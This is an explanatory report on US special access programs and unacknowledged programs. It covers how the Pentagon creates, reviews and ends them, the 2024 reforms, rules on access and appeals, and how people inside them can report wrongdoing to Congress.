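# Special Access Programs, Unacknowledged Programs and Compartmented Oversight in the United States

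## What is a special access program?

A special access program, or SAP, is a set of protections that the United States government gives particular classified information, beyond those its classification level normally requires. It works mainly by limiting access to a list of named people. Anyone not on the list may not see the information, even with the highest security clearance. The Pentagon runs the best-known SAPs, which protect new weapons, technologies and military operations. Officials will discuss some of these programs in outline but will not acknowledge that others exist.

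A special access program (SAP) adds protection to information already classified at one of three levels. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the presidential order on which the classification system rests, sets those levels and bars officials from creating others. Popular accounts often mistakenly place SAPs at a level "above top secret".

### Levels, clearances and need to know

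Classification levels rank information by the harm that an official could reasonably expect from a leak. A leak of Confidential information would damage national security, a leak of Secret information would damage it seriously, and a leak of Top Secret information would do "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower level in cases of significant doubt. The government must own or control the information or have had it produced, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources and scientific matters that bear on national security. Whether inside or outside a SAP, officials may not classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

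The Obama administration's order lets a person see classified information only if they have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. People often confuse a clearance with a need to know. A clearance is a general judgement that the government can trust someone with information at a given level. The order defines need to know as a finding by the executive branch that a person requires particular information for a lawful and authorized government function. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle a sonar engineer to see Top Secret war plans. Because the executive branch makes the finding, outsiders cannot certify their own need.

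In ordinary classified work, which the Pentagon calls "collateral", the person holding a document usually decides whether a colleague needs it. This can be a weak check, because colleagues tend to be obliging and many people have access to classified networks. An older Department of Defense regulation, written under a previous executive order, required officials to first apply need to know rigorously to collateral information, so that they would use SAP controls only where the threat or the sensitivity of the material called for exceptional protection.

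In a SAP, whoever controls the access list decides who may see the information, rather than each individual holder. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the directive that now governs Pentagon SAPs, sets four tests for access: a person must have a valid need to know, hold the necessary clearance, meet any further personnel-security conditions, and contribute to running or overseeing the program. Under the last test, someone who merely ought to be informed, or who would find the information useful for other work, does not obviously qualify. Someone who passes is "read in", meaning that the program's managers formally grant access after the person signs a nondisclosure agreement specific to the program. The extra security measures can also include special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover stories, according to the Federation of American Scientists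 (2013), a research group that has long tracked government secrecy.

Information in a SAP can be harder to access than its classification level suggests. A Secret fact inside a SAP may have a few dozen readers, far fewer than the thousands who receive an ordinary Top Secret report.

### Who may create one, and on what grounds

Under the Obama administration's order, only twelve officials can create a special access program unless the President authorizes someone else. They are the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence (who heads the intelligence agencies collectively), the secretaries of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy, and the principal deputy of each. The Director of National Intelligence has the authority to create programs about intelligence sources, methods and activities, except for military operational, strategic and tactical programs.

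These officials must keep the number of SAPs "at an absolute minimum", and they need one of two grounds to start one. The Department of Defense repeats both grounds in its 2024 directive:

- The vulnerability of specific information, or the threat to it, is exceptional, and ordinary protection for information at that level is not enough.
- A statute requires the program.

The first ground has two parts, and an official has to find that both are met. A very dangerous secret that ordinary Top Secret handling would protect does not qualify, and neither does a poorly protected secret that nobody is especially trying to steal. Cost, speed and convenience are not criteria. At the Pentagon, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can approve SAP protection for new information. A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), describes the approval process.

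The checks on this power are mostly internal. Each year the agency head or principal deputy must review every SAP and decide whether it still meets the order's requirements, so the office that made the original finding also reviews it. The National Security Advisor can ask for a briefing on any program. The only body outside the agency with regular access is the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small unit of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government. An agency head can limit that access to ISOO's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for programs that are "extraordinarily sensitive and vulnerable". An official who knowingly, willfully or negligently creates or continues a SAP against the rules risks sanctions ranging from a reprimand to removal. Nobody outside government can go to court to enforce the order, because it expressly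 creates no such right.

Because the rules rest on an executive order, a president could rewrite them at any time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) notes that the classification system runs almost entirely on such orders, with nuclear-weapons information as the main exception. Executive Order 13526 still appears to be in force. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the office's director described the order in the present tense as the source of the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. ISOO has issued classification guidance since then, and its list of notices, which runs into November 2026, has no entry about a replacement.

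### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived

SAPs also fall into three kinds, based on how much the government will admit about them. The 2024 directive does not define these kinds, but the Federation of American Scientists does, and its definitions match general usage.

An **acknowledged SAP** is one whose existence officials may admit, though its details stay classified. The F-117, the Air Force's first stealth combat aircraft, became one in November 1988, when the Pentagon released a single blurry photograph of it after years of refusing to discuss the plane. The Pentagon still kept secret how the aircraft evaded radar.

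An **unacknowledged SAP** is one whose existence is classified. People who have been read in may not mention it in front of people who have not. The federation names Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket intended for missile defense, as a former example and describes it as a case of "occasional eccentricity". The Pentagon's Inspector General audited the program.

A **waived SAP** is an unacknowledged SAP that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress. The defense committees receive regular reports on the other two kinds. According to the federation, eight members of Congress may be told about a waived SAP, all of them senior members of those committees.

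Confirmed examples of waived SAPs are hard to give. While a program runs, naming it would disclose a classified fact, and hardly anyone outside it is in a position to do so. A Freedom of Information Act request does not help, because the Obama administration's order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that records exist whenever their existence is itself classified. Programs are sometimes made public. The older Department of Defense regulation had a procedure for moving a SAP from unacknowledged to acknowledged, with letters to Congress and normally a 14-day wait before any announcement. But such an announcement can describe an aircraft or a sensor without mentioning how many members of Congress knew about it beforehand. Some programs that are now public may once have been waived, and an outsider would have little way of telling.

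### The wider family

Intelligence agencies run controlled access programs, or CAPs, which do much the same job as SAPs under a different chain of command. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Pentagon official has had the task of making sure the two systems' names and abbreviations do not conflict. The Pentagon also has a lighter system called alternative compensatory control measures. Officials use it when they want stricter need-to-know limits than collateral handling provides but do not think the material warrants a full SAP. Congress has put these measures under their own reporting law, in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, which requires a 30-day wait between notifying the defense committees and starting a program, except in urgent cases.

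| Family | What it mainly protects | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon SAPs | Weapons, technology, military operations, some intelligence work | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Nuclear-weapons SAPs | Especially sensitive nuclear-weapons work, which the Atomic Energy Act also covers | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy |
| Intelligence CAPs | Intelligence sources, methods and activities | Director of National Intelligence |
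| SAPs elsewhere in government | Sensitive work at the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments | The head of each department, or the principal deputy |
| Alternative compensatory control measures | Classified Pentagon information that needs more than collateral handling and less than a SAP | Department of Defense |

The families overlap in practice. A weapon can have one access list for its design and another for the intelligence that shaped it, and anyone who works with both the design and the intelligence needs to be on both lists.

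### Why compartments, and what they cost

Special access programs restrict who knows a secret because every additional person could sell it, lose it or talk about it, and a clearance reduces that risk without removing it. Compartments also limit the damage, since a spy inside one program can betray that program but has to start again to reach another. The argument for them is strongest for information that loses most of its value once an opponent has it. Stealth is the standard example, because an air force that learns which shapes and materials defeat its radars can begin designing different radars.

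The F-117 is a fair test of SAP protections because its history is now public. It first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, and the Air Force flew it at night from a remote base in Nevada for five more years before acknowledging it. During that time, newspapers reported that a stealth fighter existed, and in 1986 a toy company sold a plastic kit of one with smooth, curved lines, although the real aircraft was made of flat facets. The program's existence had leaked, but the design, which mattered most, largely had not. The plane went on to strike heavily defended targets in Baghdad in 1991. Nobody can show that ordinary Top Secret handling would have failed, because the program ran only once, with SAP protections in place.

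One drawback of SAPs is that they hinder everyday work. John Plumb, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, complained that SAP controls "make it very difficult to talk back and forth even between components" of the department (Defense One, *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret*, 2024). He wanted to move material from SAPs down to Top Secret and described the benefit to military users as massive. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made a similar complaint about classification in general, writing that outdated procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes" (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*; the department now calls itself the Department of War). His memo covers all classified documents, so it bears on SAPs only indirectly, but both officials had good reason to favor effective secrecy and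 still thought the existing controls were too obstructive.

The deeper worry is that mistakes will go uncorrected. The ordinary classification system has ways to catch its own errors, but nearly all of them depend on someone knowing that there is something to check. The Obama administration's order encourages people who hold classified information to challenge its status if they think it improper, and protects them from retribution. Only holders can make these challenges, and a SAP is designed to limit their number. Members of the public can request a declassification review, but they have to know roughly what to ask for. An engineer who would have noticed that a design was too heavy, or an auditor who would have questioned a bill, never hears of the program.

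Outside review is limited even for secrets whose existence is public. The interagency panel that hears final appeals over classification had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) traced over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines. The last government-wide figures on classification decisions are from 2017, when officials made 58,501 original decisions and about 49 million derivative ones. A derivative decision carries an existing classification over into a new document. ISOO then stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

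Congress has at times concluded that SAPs did more harm than good. After a run of expensive failures, the House Armed Services Committee wrote in a 1991 report, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that the special access system was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support". By 2013 the federation was hearing such complaints less often. It credited this partly to changes in Congress and partly to the Pentagon becoming "less improvisational and freewheeling" about running SAPs. It noted that the department had just published its instruction on managing them, whereas the 1997 version had been too sensitive to release. The federation said it was "impossible to say" whether the programs had also become more successful.

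## How does the Pentagon create and review one?

On September 12, 2024, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved two documents that rewrote the Pentagon's rules for running SAPs. The SAP policy directive names the committees and their members. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), instruction number 5205.11, sets out the procedure step by step.

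In a hypothetical case, a Navy laboratory learns to find submerged submarines from the faint wake they leave on the surface. Its managers doubt that ordinary Top Secret handling is enough, because an enemy who heard of the method could send its submarines deeper.

### From a project number to a decision

Each military service has a Special Access Program Central Office, or SAPCO, to manage its SAPs. A Pentagon-wide SAPCO manages the whole system, and its director reports to the Deputy Secretary. The Navy's SAPCO starts by asking the Pentagon-wide office to open a "project" for the wake sensor. That office gives the project a unique number and places it in a holding area called the Transitional Repository. The holding area is itself a SAP umbrella, so the sensor seems to get SAP-level secrecy before any committee has agreed that the sensor needs it.

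The Navy then has 45 days to submit a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why collateral handling won't protect it, propose an acknowledged or unacknowledged SAP, recommend whether to share the information with allies, and state the conditions under which special protection should end. Those conditions could be the most useful part of the plan, because the Navy must write them before it has a program staff and budget to defend.

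Next, the director of the Pentagon-wide SAPCO convenes the SAP Senior Working Group, a committee of SAPCO heads, to assess the plan. A project can end in three ways:

- The sensor joins an existing SAP that already protects similar information.
- The sensor gets a new SAP.
- The group finds that the sensor does not meet the criteria for SAP protection, and the project terminates.

The instruction favors joining an existing SAP and describes adding new umbrellas and compartments as "rare". If the project ends, the sensor would normally stay classified under ordinary rules.

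A project also moves automatically to termination if 210 days pass with no decision and no waiver. Since the plan is due on day 45, the reviewers have at least 165 days to decide. Delay usually favors whoever already has secrecy, but here it works against them. The waiver is the weak point, because the instruction doesn't name an official to approve one for smaller projects. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can extend the deadline for a project that would create a new umbrella. The sponsoring service's leadership must endorse any waiver request in writing.

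### Umbrellas, compartments and sub-compartments

Pentagon SAPs form a hierarchy, with umbrellas at the top, compartments beneath them, and sub-compartments in the third tier and below. If there were already an umbrella for undersea warfare with a compartment for finding submarines, the wake sensor could become a sub-compartment of that compartment. Each of the three would count as a SAP, so knowing the total number of SAPs would tell an outsider little about how many secrets they cover.

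The umbrella and compartment in this example are structural SAPs, which organize the hierarchy but protect no distinct information themselves. The wake sensor's sub-compartment is a content SAP, which does protect distinct information and cannot have anything beneath it. If the Navy later wanted a separate access list for the sensor's software, it could not put one under the sensor's existing SAP.

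Someone read in to the umbrella also gets access to the compartments and sub-compartments below it, unless the Pentagon-wide director makes an exception, while someone read in only to the wake sensor gets access only to that. The Department of Defense therefore tells its staff to protect information at the lowest possible tier.

The 2024 rules also separate SAPs by how widely the Pentagon intends to share them. Joint Force Integration SAPs are for capabilities that several parts of the military need to use together, and a service can let officials at fairly junior levels approve access to them. Strategic Enabler SAPs protect capabilities that support long-term competition with rival powers. They are shared more narrowly, and only a service's SAPCO or the program manager can approve access. Approvers may consider whether a candidate could help related programs work together for a Joint Force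 Integration SAP, but not for a Strategic Enabler SAP. The wake sensor could plausibly go in either group, depending on whether the Navy cared more about getting it to fleet planners or about keeping the enemy from suspecting it existed.

### Who has to approve it

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Add information to an existing SAP | Pentagon-wide SAPCO director, with the working group's agreement |
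| Create a compartment or sub-compartment for information that is not novel | Pentagon-wide SAPCO director, with the working group's agreement |
| Create a SAP at any tier for "new and novel" information | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Create or close an umbrella | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Close a compartment or sub-compartment | Pentagon-wide SAPCO director, with the working group's agreement |
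| Give an unacknowledged SAP waived status | Secretary of Defense |

A new umbrella also has to wait until 30 days after the defense committees in Congress receive written notice.

A lot depends on the word "novel", which neither 2024 document defines. If the working group considers the wake sensor a new kind of secret, the Deputy Secretary decides. If the group considers it one more way of finding submarines, the director can place it in an existing SAP without the Deputy Secretary seeing the proposal. Some filter is reasonable, since the Deputy Secretary's approval would soon become a formality if every routine placement required it, but the people applying the filter are the ones who run SAPs.

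Legal review has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's 2024 directive requires the Pentagon's General Counsel to review any project plan that results in a new umbrella, compartment or sub-compartment. It does not require that review for a plan that adds information to an existing SAP, which is the outcome the rules favor. Navy lawyers would still have to review the wake sensor later, before operational commanders could plan with it.

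### How independent are the reviewers?

Two bodies sit above the working group. The Senior Review Group settles disagreements and has no designated chair. Its members represent the officials on the top body, the SAP Oversight Committee. The Deputy Secretary chairs that committee, whose 20 members include five under secretaries of defense, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the General Counsel, the chief information officer, the head of cost analysis, and senior civilian and military leaders of the services. If officials disagree about a proposal, it moves up to the next body, and any recommendation that reaches the Deputy Secretary must include the dissenting views.

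The working group has ten votes. The Pentagon-wide SAPCO director, who chairs it, has one, and the SAPCO directors of four under secretaries, the three military departments, the special operations office and the Joint Staff have the rest. Representatives of the General Counsel, the budget office, the cost analysts, the chief information officer and the Marine Corps attend without a vote. So the people best placed to ask whether a program is lawful or affordable can speak at this level but cannot block anything by voting. The instruction sends disagreements to a higher level but does not specify whether a non-voting member's objection counts as one.

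All ten voters are Pentagon officials who run SAP offices, but the Army's representative has no obvious reason to indulge the Navy. A group that sees every service's programs is also more likely than an outsider to notice that the Air Force already protects something similar, and the 2024 rules require reviewers to prevent such duplication. The voters are less likely to challenge one another over excessive secrecy, because each will eventually bring a proposal of their own.

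Some officials have overlapping roles. The same under secretary can both manage and oversee a SAP, and the instruction then requires coordination with the other overseers. The Pentagon-wide SAPCO director chairs the working group, serves as executive secretary of both higher bodies, and reports to the Deputy Secretary. The Deputy Secretary chairs the top committee and makes the final decision on novel programs. Nobody from outside the department votes at any stage.

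### The annual review, and what happens when a SAP ends

The Obama administration's order requires an annual review of SAPs. The services and offices that use a SAP first confirm that its information still needs SAP protection. The officials who oversee the SAP then make a recommendation, and the Oversight Committee decides. The committee also considers whether to share the program more widely, whether it could end, and whether each waived SAP still needs its waived status. Neither 2024 document requires the department to publish how many SAPs or waivers the review ends.

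Another check comes as the wake sensor nears operational use. The Navy must nominate it for use by the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, at least 18 months before it is due to enter service or as soon as tests show that it works, whichever comes first. The officials who handle the request must consider whether the sensor still needs SAP protection, in whole or in part. This may be a better time to ask than the annual review, because commanders who want the sensor will now find the access list a nuisance. The Navy can ask for a waiver from this requirement too.

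Ending a SAP, which the Pentagon calls disestablishing it, starts with a proposal to the working group. The SAP stays protected while staff close out its contracts, property, records and access lists. The Pentagon then terminates the SAP if its information has moved to collateral handling or another SAP, or if nothing is left to protect. If the Pentagon no longer uses the information but still considers it too sensitive for ordinary handling, it archives the SAP.

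Archiving a SAP restricts access to it further. Its existing protections stay in place, but people who had access while it was running lose it. Only the SAPCOs of the services that used the program, those of its overseers, and the Pentagon-wide SAPCO keep access, though they can let others in when current work requires it. An engineer who spent ten years on the wake sensor would lose access, and an auditor with a question after archiving would have to ask one of the offices that had run or overseen the program. The annual review covers all Pentagon SAPs, but the instruction does not make clear whether an archived SAP still counts as one.

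### What auditors, cost analysts and testers can see

The Pentagon's inspector general is the department's main internal investigator. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Policy* (2010), the directive in force before the reform, required the inspector general to keep enough SAP-trained staff to inspect, investigate and audit these programs. The 2024 directive drops this requirement. The inspector general keeps its powers, which come from statute, but its staff still need access to each program they examine.

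The older rules also made that access easier to claim. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013), an earlier version of the instruction, said that employees with legal, audit, investigative or similar oversight duties "must be deemed to have need to know", though the official who approved access decided how much they needed. The 2024 documents drop that sentence, so auditors can no longer cite it to a reluctant program manager. The documents keep "oversight" as a valid reason for access, and they have the Pentagon-wide SAPCO run a process that gives contract auditors the information they need while limiting detailed briefings.

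The director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent cost adviser, sits on the Oversight Committee and advises the Secretary on the cost of capabilities that SAPs protect. In 2010, this advisory duty covered only SAPs for developing and buying equipment. However, the requirements for starting a program have dropped some cost information. In 2013, a sponsor had to submit budget information and an estimate of how many people would have access in the first year. The required contents of a 2024 project plan include neither, although a sponsor could add them.

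Operational testers, who check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, have less written authority to rely on. The 2010 directive required the testing director to request access for staff, judge whether tests were adequate, and evaluate whether the systems in these programs were effective and could survive in combat. The 2024 directive has one sentence on the director's role, which is to identify which acquisition SAPs to oversee, in coordination with two of the SAPCOs. The director has no seat on any of the three review bodies. The office has also shrunk from 126 staff to 30, and officials have removed 90 programs from its oversight, according to Government Accountability Office figures in The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Those figures cover all its work, secret or not, but an office of 30 will struggle to spare many people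 for programs that are hard to discuss and take a long time to get access to.

### What the 2023–24 reform changed

Hicks began the reform with a July 2023 memo, which was incorporated into the 2024 documents. Late in 2023 she signed another memo, on secret space programs. John Plumb, the space policy official who had complained about SAP controls, said it "completely rewrites" an older policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD's Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*. The memo was meant to reduce the use of SAP status and allow more sharing with allies and industry.

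Under the old rules, if the Navy already had a SAP whose scope covered submarine detection, its own SAPCO could have approved a new compartment for the wake sensor and then notified the Pentagon-wide office. Otherwise the Navy would have needed a new SAP, which the Secretary or Deputy Secretary had to approve. Under the 2013 timetable, a proposal went through all three bodies to a decision by day 180, leaving 30 days for Congress before the same 210-day limit.

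A sample memo in the Department of Defense's 2013 instruction shows how much one approval could cover. It is a request for the Deputy Secretary to create GREEN TREE, a fictional Army program about "foreign military critical car parts", with two sub-compartments already planned. Signing it would also approve mandatory polygraphs and an exemption from the usual contractor inspections.

The reform ended the services' power to approve their own compartments, which was probably the weakest point of the old system. It also grouped similar secrets from different services, making it harder for them to build separate collections of SAPs around the same technology. But some programs that once needed the Deputy Secretary's signature can now start with the agreement of the working group and its chair. Without figures on how many programs take each route, it is hard to tell whether scrutiny has increased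 overall.

The 2013 instruction required lawyers to check every SAP's annual report for compliance with laws, executive orders and department policy. The 2024 instruction does not require a matching annual check, although individual services may still carry one out.

The published text of the 2024 rules had not changed by mid-2025, and no replacement has come to light since. The changes since January 2025 have been peripheral. An Air Force memo altered the appeals process for people who lose SAP access (Federal News Network, 2026). Deputy Secretary Feinberg's October 2026 memo on classification orders a pilot of AI tools within 180 days. If the pilot succeeds, the tools will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, ExecutiveGov reported. The Pentagon-wide SAPCO director issues a classification guide for each SAP umbrella, and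 it is unclear whether those guides would go into the new system.

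## What binds the people inside an unacknowledged program?

Suppose the Navy gets its compartment for the wake sensor, makes it unacknowledged, and then needs a physicist who works for a contractor. She can't apply, because nobody may tell her the program exists and the rules forbid self-nomination. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), only someone who already has access to a program can nominate another person for it.

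### Nomination and the access decision

The nominator fills in a program access request and explains why the physicist needs the information. The package also includes a screening questionnaire from the past year, explanations of any "yes" answers, and the security form for her employer's contract. A vetting official checks her clearance and confirms that she is enrolled in continuous vetting, the ongoing record checks that cleared people undergo. The program's manager confirms her need to know, a security officer makes a recommendation, and an official called the access approval authority decides. If a "yes" answer looks damaging, the security officer asks counterintelligence staff for current threat information.

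If a nominee lacks a final clearance or is not in continuous vetting, the nominator can write a "letter of compelling need", which must describe her unique skills and explain why nobody else could do the job. The service's Special Access Program Central Office (SAPCO) decides, and it does not reconsider refusals.

A person with access to one Joint Force Integration SAP should not be refused access to another of the same type and sensitivity, provided they have a need to know and nothing new has come up. This rule does not apply to Strategic Enabler SAPs. A military service can also cap the number of places in a program, and someone who works on the same SAP as both a reserve officer and a contractor takes up two places.

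The Pentagon can require a polygraph of anyone with SAP access. A counterintelligence exam asks about matters such as espionage, while an issue-based exam follows a specific allegation. Refusing either means immediate suspension, but the rules don't allow a poor result on a counterintelligence exam to be the only basis for denying access. Only the Deputy Secretary can make a polygraph a condition of entry, and it must then apply to every candidate.

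### The agreement

A physicist joining an unacknowledged program signs a program indoctrination agreement before her first briefing, so she accepts its terms without knowing what she will be keeping secret. If she refuses, she gets no access, and a security officer reports the refusal in writing. The Department of Defense treats the agreement as an enforceable contract between her and the government.

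A person inside the program also has duties outside work. She must report private foreign travel 30 days ahead, and visiting a foreign embassy in the United States counts as foreign travel. She must send security staff anything she plans to publish that might contain program information, even after she leaves.

A participant's access ends when she no longer needs it. It also normally ends after an absence of more than 180 days, including parental leave. At a debriefing, a security officer goes over the penalties for disclosure and what she may put on a résumé. If she won't sign the acknowledgment, the officer debriefs her aloud in front of a witness and records the refusal. Whether or not she signs, her nondisclosure agreement binds her until the government releases her in writing, which it has no obligation to do.

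### Names, rooms and what she may say

An unacknowledged program still has a nickname and a short identifier. Staff can mark these no higher than controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't classified. A name like GREEN TREE reveals nothing until someone connects it to a subject, so it is the connection that needs protecting.

Classified SAP documents normally carry a "special access required" marking. A service's SAPCO can approve exceptions to the marking rules as part of a plan to hide signs of the program, and must report them at the annual review.

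Officials can apply the label "Handle Via Special Access Channels Only" to material, even unclassified material, that is not itself SAP information but that they consider too revealing to circulate. Normally, only people with access to at least one SAP or a comparable intelligence program may see it. Staff may send unclassified material with this label by First-Class Mail but not by ordinary email. The Department of Defense concedes in the manual that the label "impedes interagency collaboration".

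The physicist may discuss the wake sensor only in an accredited SAP facility or in certain rooms accredited for intelligence work, and everyone in the conversation must have access to the program. A rotating light may warn people inside a facility when an outsider enters. Her employer must also check her performance reviews for program details before passing them on, so a manager without access may be judging work that nobody is allowed to describe to him.

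If a colleague asks someone with access to an unacknowledged Navy program whether it exists, she cannot confirm it. Denying it is also risky, because if she later declined to answer another question, her silence would stand out. Her safest reply is probably the one she would give to any question about classified work. If someone without access tries to get program information from her, she must report it immediately.

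Some of the manual's rules help conceal an agency's connection to a program. Government staff visiting a SAP site should consider whether their identification would reveal which agency they work for. A company sounding out a possible subcontractor may discuss only topics of general interest, without linking them to the agency or the work. Neither rule authorizes a false explanation, so the cover stories that the Federation of American Scientists mentions would have to rest on some other authority.

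### Losing access, and appealing

For a long time, people could lose access to a SAP without finding out. The best evidence is in a 1993 review by GAO, Congress's auditors. *DOD Special Access Programs* examined whether the services were following an existing Pentagon regulation, which required written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to a higher authority before a service finally denied or revoked a military or civilian employee's access.

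The auditors had to rely on cases that the services supplied, because the Pentagon kept no central record of SAP denials. It also did not know how many people had SAP access, though it believed the number was above 200,000. The auditors picked 30 cases at random from the 70 that the Navy listed for a nine-month period, and read all of the roughly two dozen Air Force cases and all six Army cases. Most of the Navy and Air Force cases involved contractor staff, whom the Pentagon did not think it owed these protections.

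No one in the Navy or Air Force cases received due process. The services did not notify them of the decision or give them reasons. In what both services called an appeal, a supervisor wrote a letter of compelling need, but the services did not tell the employee about the letter or the decision. Some people therefore regained access without knowing they had lost it. The Army had discharged three of its six people before deciding their cases, and it followed the regulation for the other three.

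The auditors also sampled 120 cases involving sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that officials handle only in formal access control systems. All three services gave people due process in these cases, although the Navy and Air Force used a weaker version. That makes it hard to argue that secrecy alone prevented due process in SAPs.

Pentagon officials replied that the regulation was never meant to cover unacknowledged programs. GAO found no such limit in the text, and an exemption would not have explained its results because the auditors had looked only at acknowledged programs. They had agreed to do so because the department was reluctant to hand over cases from unacknowledged programs, which it said made up 10 to 20 percent of all SAPs. The Pentagon also argued that waiving the appeal procedures used for SCI provided due process. Such a waiver needed the Deputy Secretary's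 approval, and a Pentagon official responsible for SAP security policy knew of none.

One weakness of the sample is that the services drew up the lists, but they had little reason to pick cases that made them look bad. A 1990 industry survey also found similar problems. One hundred contractors described more than 200 programs, though more than a third of the companies asked did not reply. In 49 percent of the programs, employees were not told that they had been nominated. In 70 percent, they got no reasons for a denial, and in 12 percent, companies fired people after a denial. In 19 percent, program managers refused to issue denials and asked contractors to withdraw the request, so there was no denial to appeal.

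The 2025 rules are better because they let service members, civilians and contractors ask for reconsideration when a SAPCO suspends or revokes their access. They are entitled to a full written explanation, any records behind the decision that could be released under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act, and a chance to respond in writing. The head of the organization that manages the program, or a designee, can then review the case.

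Some of the old problems remain:

- **First-time nominees:** If the access approval authority turns the physicist down, the reasons go to her nominator, who can simply drop the nomination. The reconsideration process is described as being for people who "have access", which seems to leave her out. She might not even know she was considered, since a questionnaire she filled in for one program stays valid across the department for a year.
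- **Need to know:** A refusal on this ground is final, although the nominator can send the same official a stronger justification.
- **Secrecy:** The head of the managing organization can certify that following a procedure would do extraordinary damage to national security. The person then gets no reconsideration, and nobody can challenge the certificate. GAO had warned in 1993 that a waiver of this kind could be used to remove due process entirely.
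- **Independence:** GAO wanted appeals to go to a separate command. The reviewer is now the head of the same organization whose SAPCO took the access away, or that official's choice. The process creates no right to go to court.

The reconsideration procedure for people who lose SAP access does not require a hearing, so it did not prevent the Air Force from ending appeal hearings in a memo that Federal News Network reported on in 2026. The lack of a hearing matters most when a case depends on whether the person is believed, because a written reply gives them no chance to answer questions or question their accuser.

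### Two rules about Congress

The Department of Defense's 2024 directive requires everyone with SAP access to notify the Pentagon-wide SAPCO, through their own service's office, when they brief members of Congress or congressional staff or give them SAP material. Contractors, their employees and representatives, and consultants may not give members or staff any SAP material without approval from the Pentagon-wide SAPCO's director.

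There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a company with a secret program has an interest in showing it to the members of Congress who vote on the program's budget, and few of them or their staff have access to it. But the rule applies equally to an employee reporting a crime. Neither provision has an exception for reports of wrongdoing, a deadline for the director to answer, or any grounds on which the director must say yes.

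Section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to implement or enforce a nondisclosure policy, form or agreement unless it includes a prescribed statement that it does not change existing law on classified information, communications with Congress, reports to an inspector general, or whistleblower protection. The section protects civilian employees of most federal agencies, but not those of the main intelligence agencies.

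A provision of the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which appears as a note to that section, goes further by requiring the statement in government secrecy agreements generally. Under a special rule, agreements signed by people outside government in connection with intelligence work must make clear that they do not bar disclosures to Congress that are essential to reporting a substantial violation of law.

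| Who wants to tell Congress | Under the 2024 directive | Under the U.S. Code |
|---|---|---|
| Navy civilian | Must notify the SAPCOs | Officials can't enforce a secrecy agreement that lacks the statement |
| Contractor on a weapons SAP | Needs the director's approval to provide SAP material | The agreement should contain the statement, which preserves existing rights but adds none |
| Contractor on an intelligence SAP | Needs the director's approval to provide SAP material | The agreement must leave room to report a substantial violation of law to Congress |

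The rules conflict most clearly for the contractor on an intelligence SAP. Under the statute, her agreement cannot prohibit a disclosure that the directive forbids without permission. A statute outranks a Pentagon directive, but this statute governs what her agreement may prohibit, and the directive is a separate rule. The Pentagon could argue that it is enforcing the directive, not the agreement, when it revokes her access. Neither the statute nor the directive mentions the other, so it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

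The directive also leaves a gap, because its first rule covers "briefing or providing" material, while its ban on contractors covers only providing it. A contractor might therefore argue that she may describe a program aloud to a member of Congress with access, as long as she hands nothing over. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the 2025 manual requires staff to coordinate all communications with Congress about SAPs through the SAPCOs.

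### Reporting an illegal program

Suppose the physicist comes to believe that the Navy is testing the wake sensor illegally. She can't use the ordinary fraud hotlines, because the Department of Defense bars them for complaints about SAPs. She must use a channel provided by the security director of the SAPCO that manages the program. Every SAP facility has to post the details prominently, and she does not need her manager's permission to call. This works well enough for reporting a colleague who pads his timesheets, but it is much less reassuring if the people breaking the law run the program, because the number comes from their own security office.

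The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent, and secrecy agreements specifically preserve reporting to inspectors general. Someone inside the program would still have to find an investigator with access to it, or ask the office to obtain access, before describing anything classified. The 2024 rules made it harder for investigators to insist on that access.

People who work for the intelligence agencies, including contractors, can also use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. They take an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can go to the committees directly, but only after notifying the agency head and getting instructions on how to do it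 securely. David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, took his complaint about alleged hidden UAP programs to the intelligence community's inspector general. The law is of little use to the physicist, whose Navy program isn't an intelligence activity.

Someone inside the program who wants to take a complaint to Congress must ask the SAPCO director for approval, which also tells the Pentagon who is complaining. Even with approval, she must tell someone who has access to the program, and for a waived SAP that may be only a handful of people in Congress. If she tells a member without access, she may have made an unauthorized disclosure, however good her reasons.

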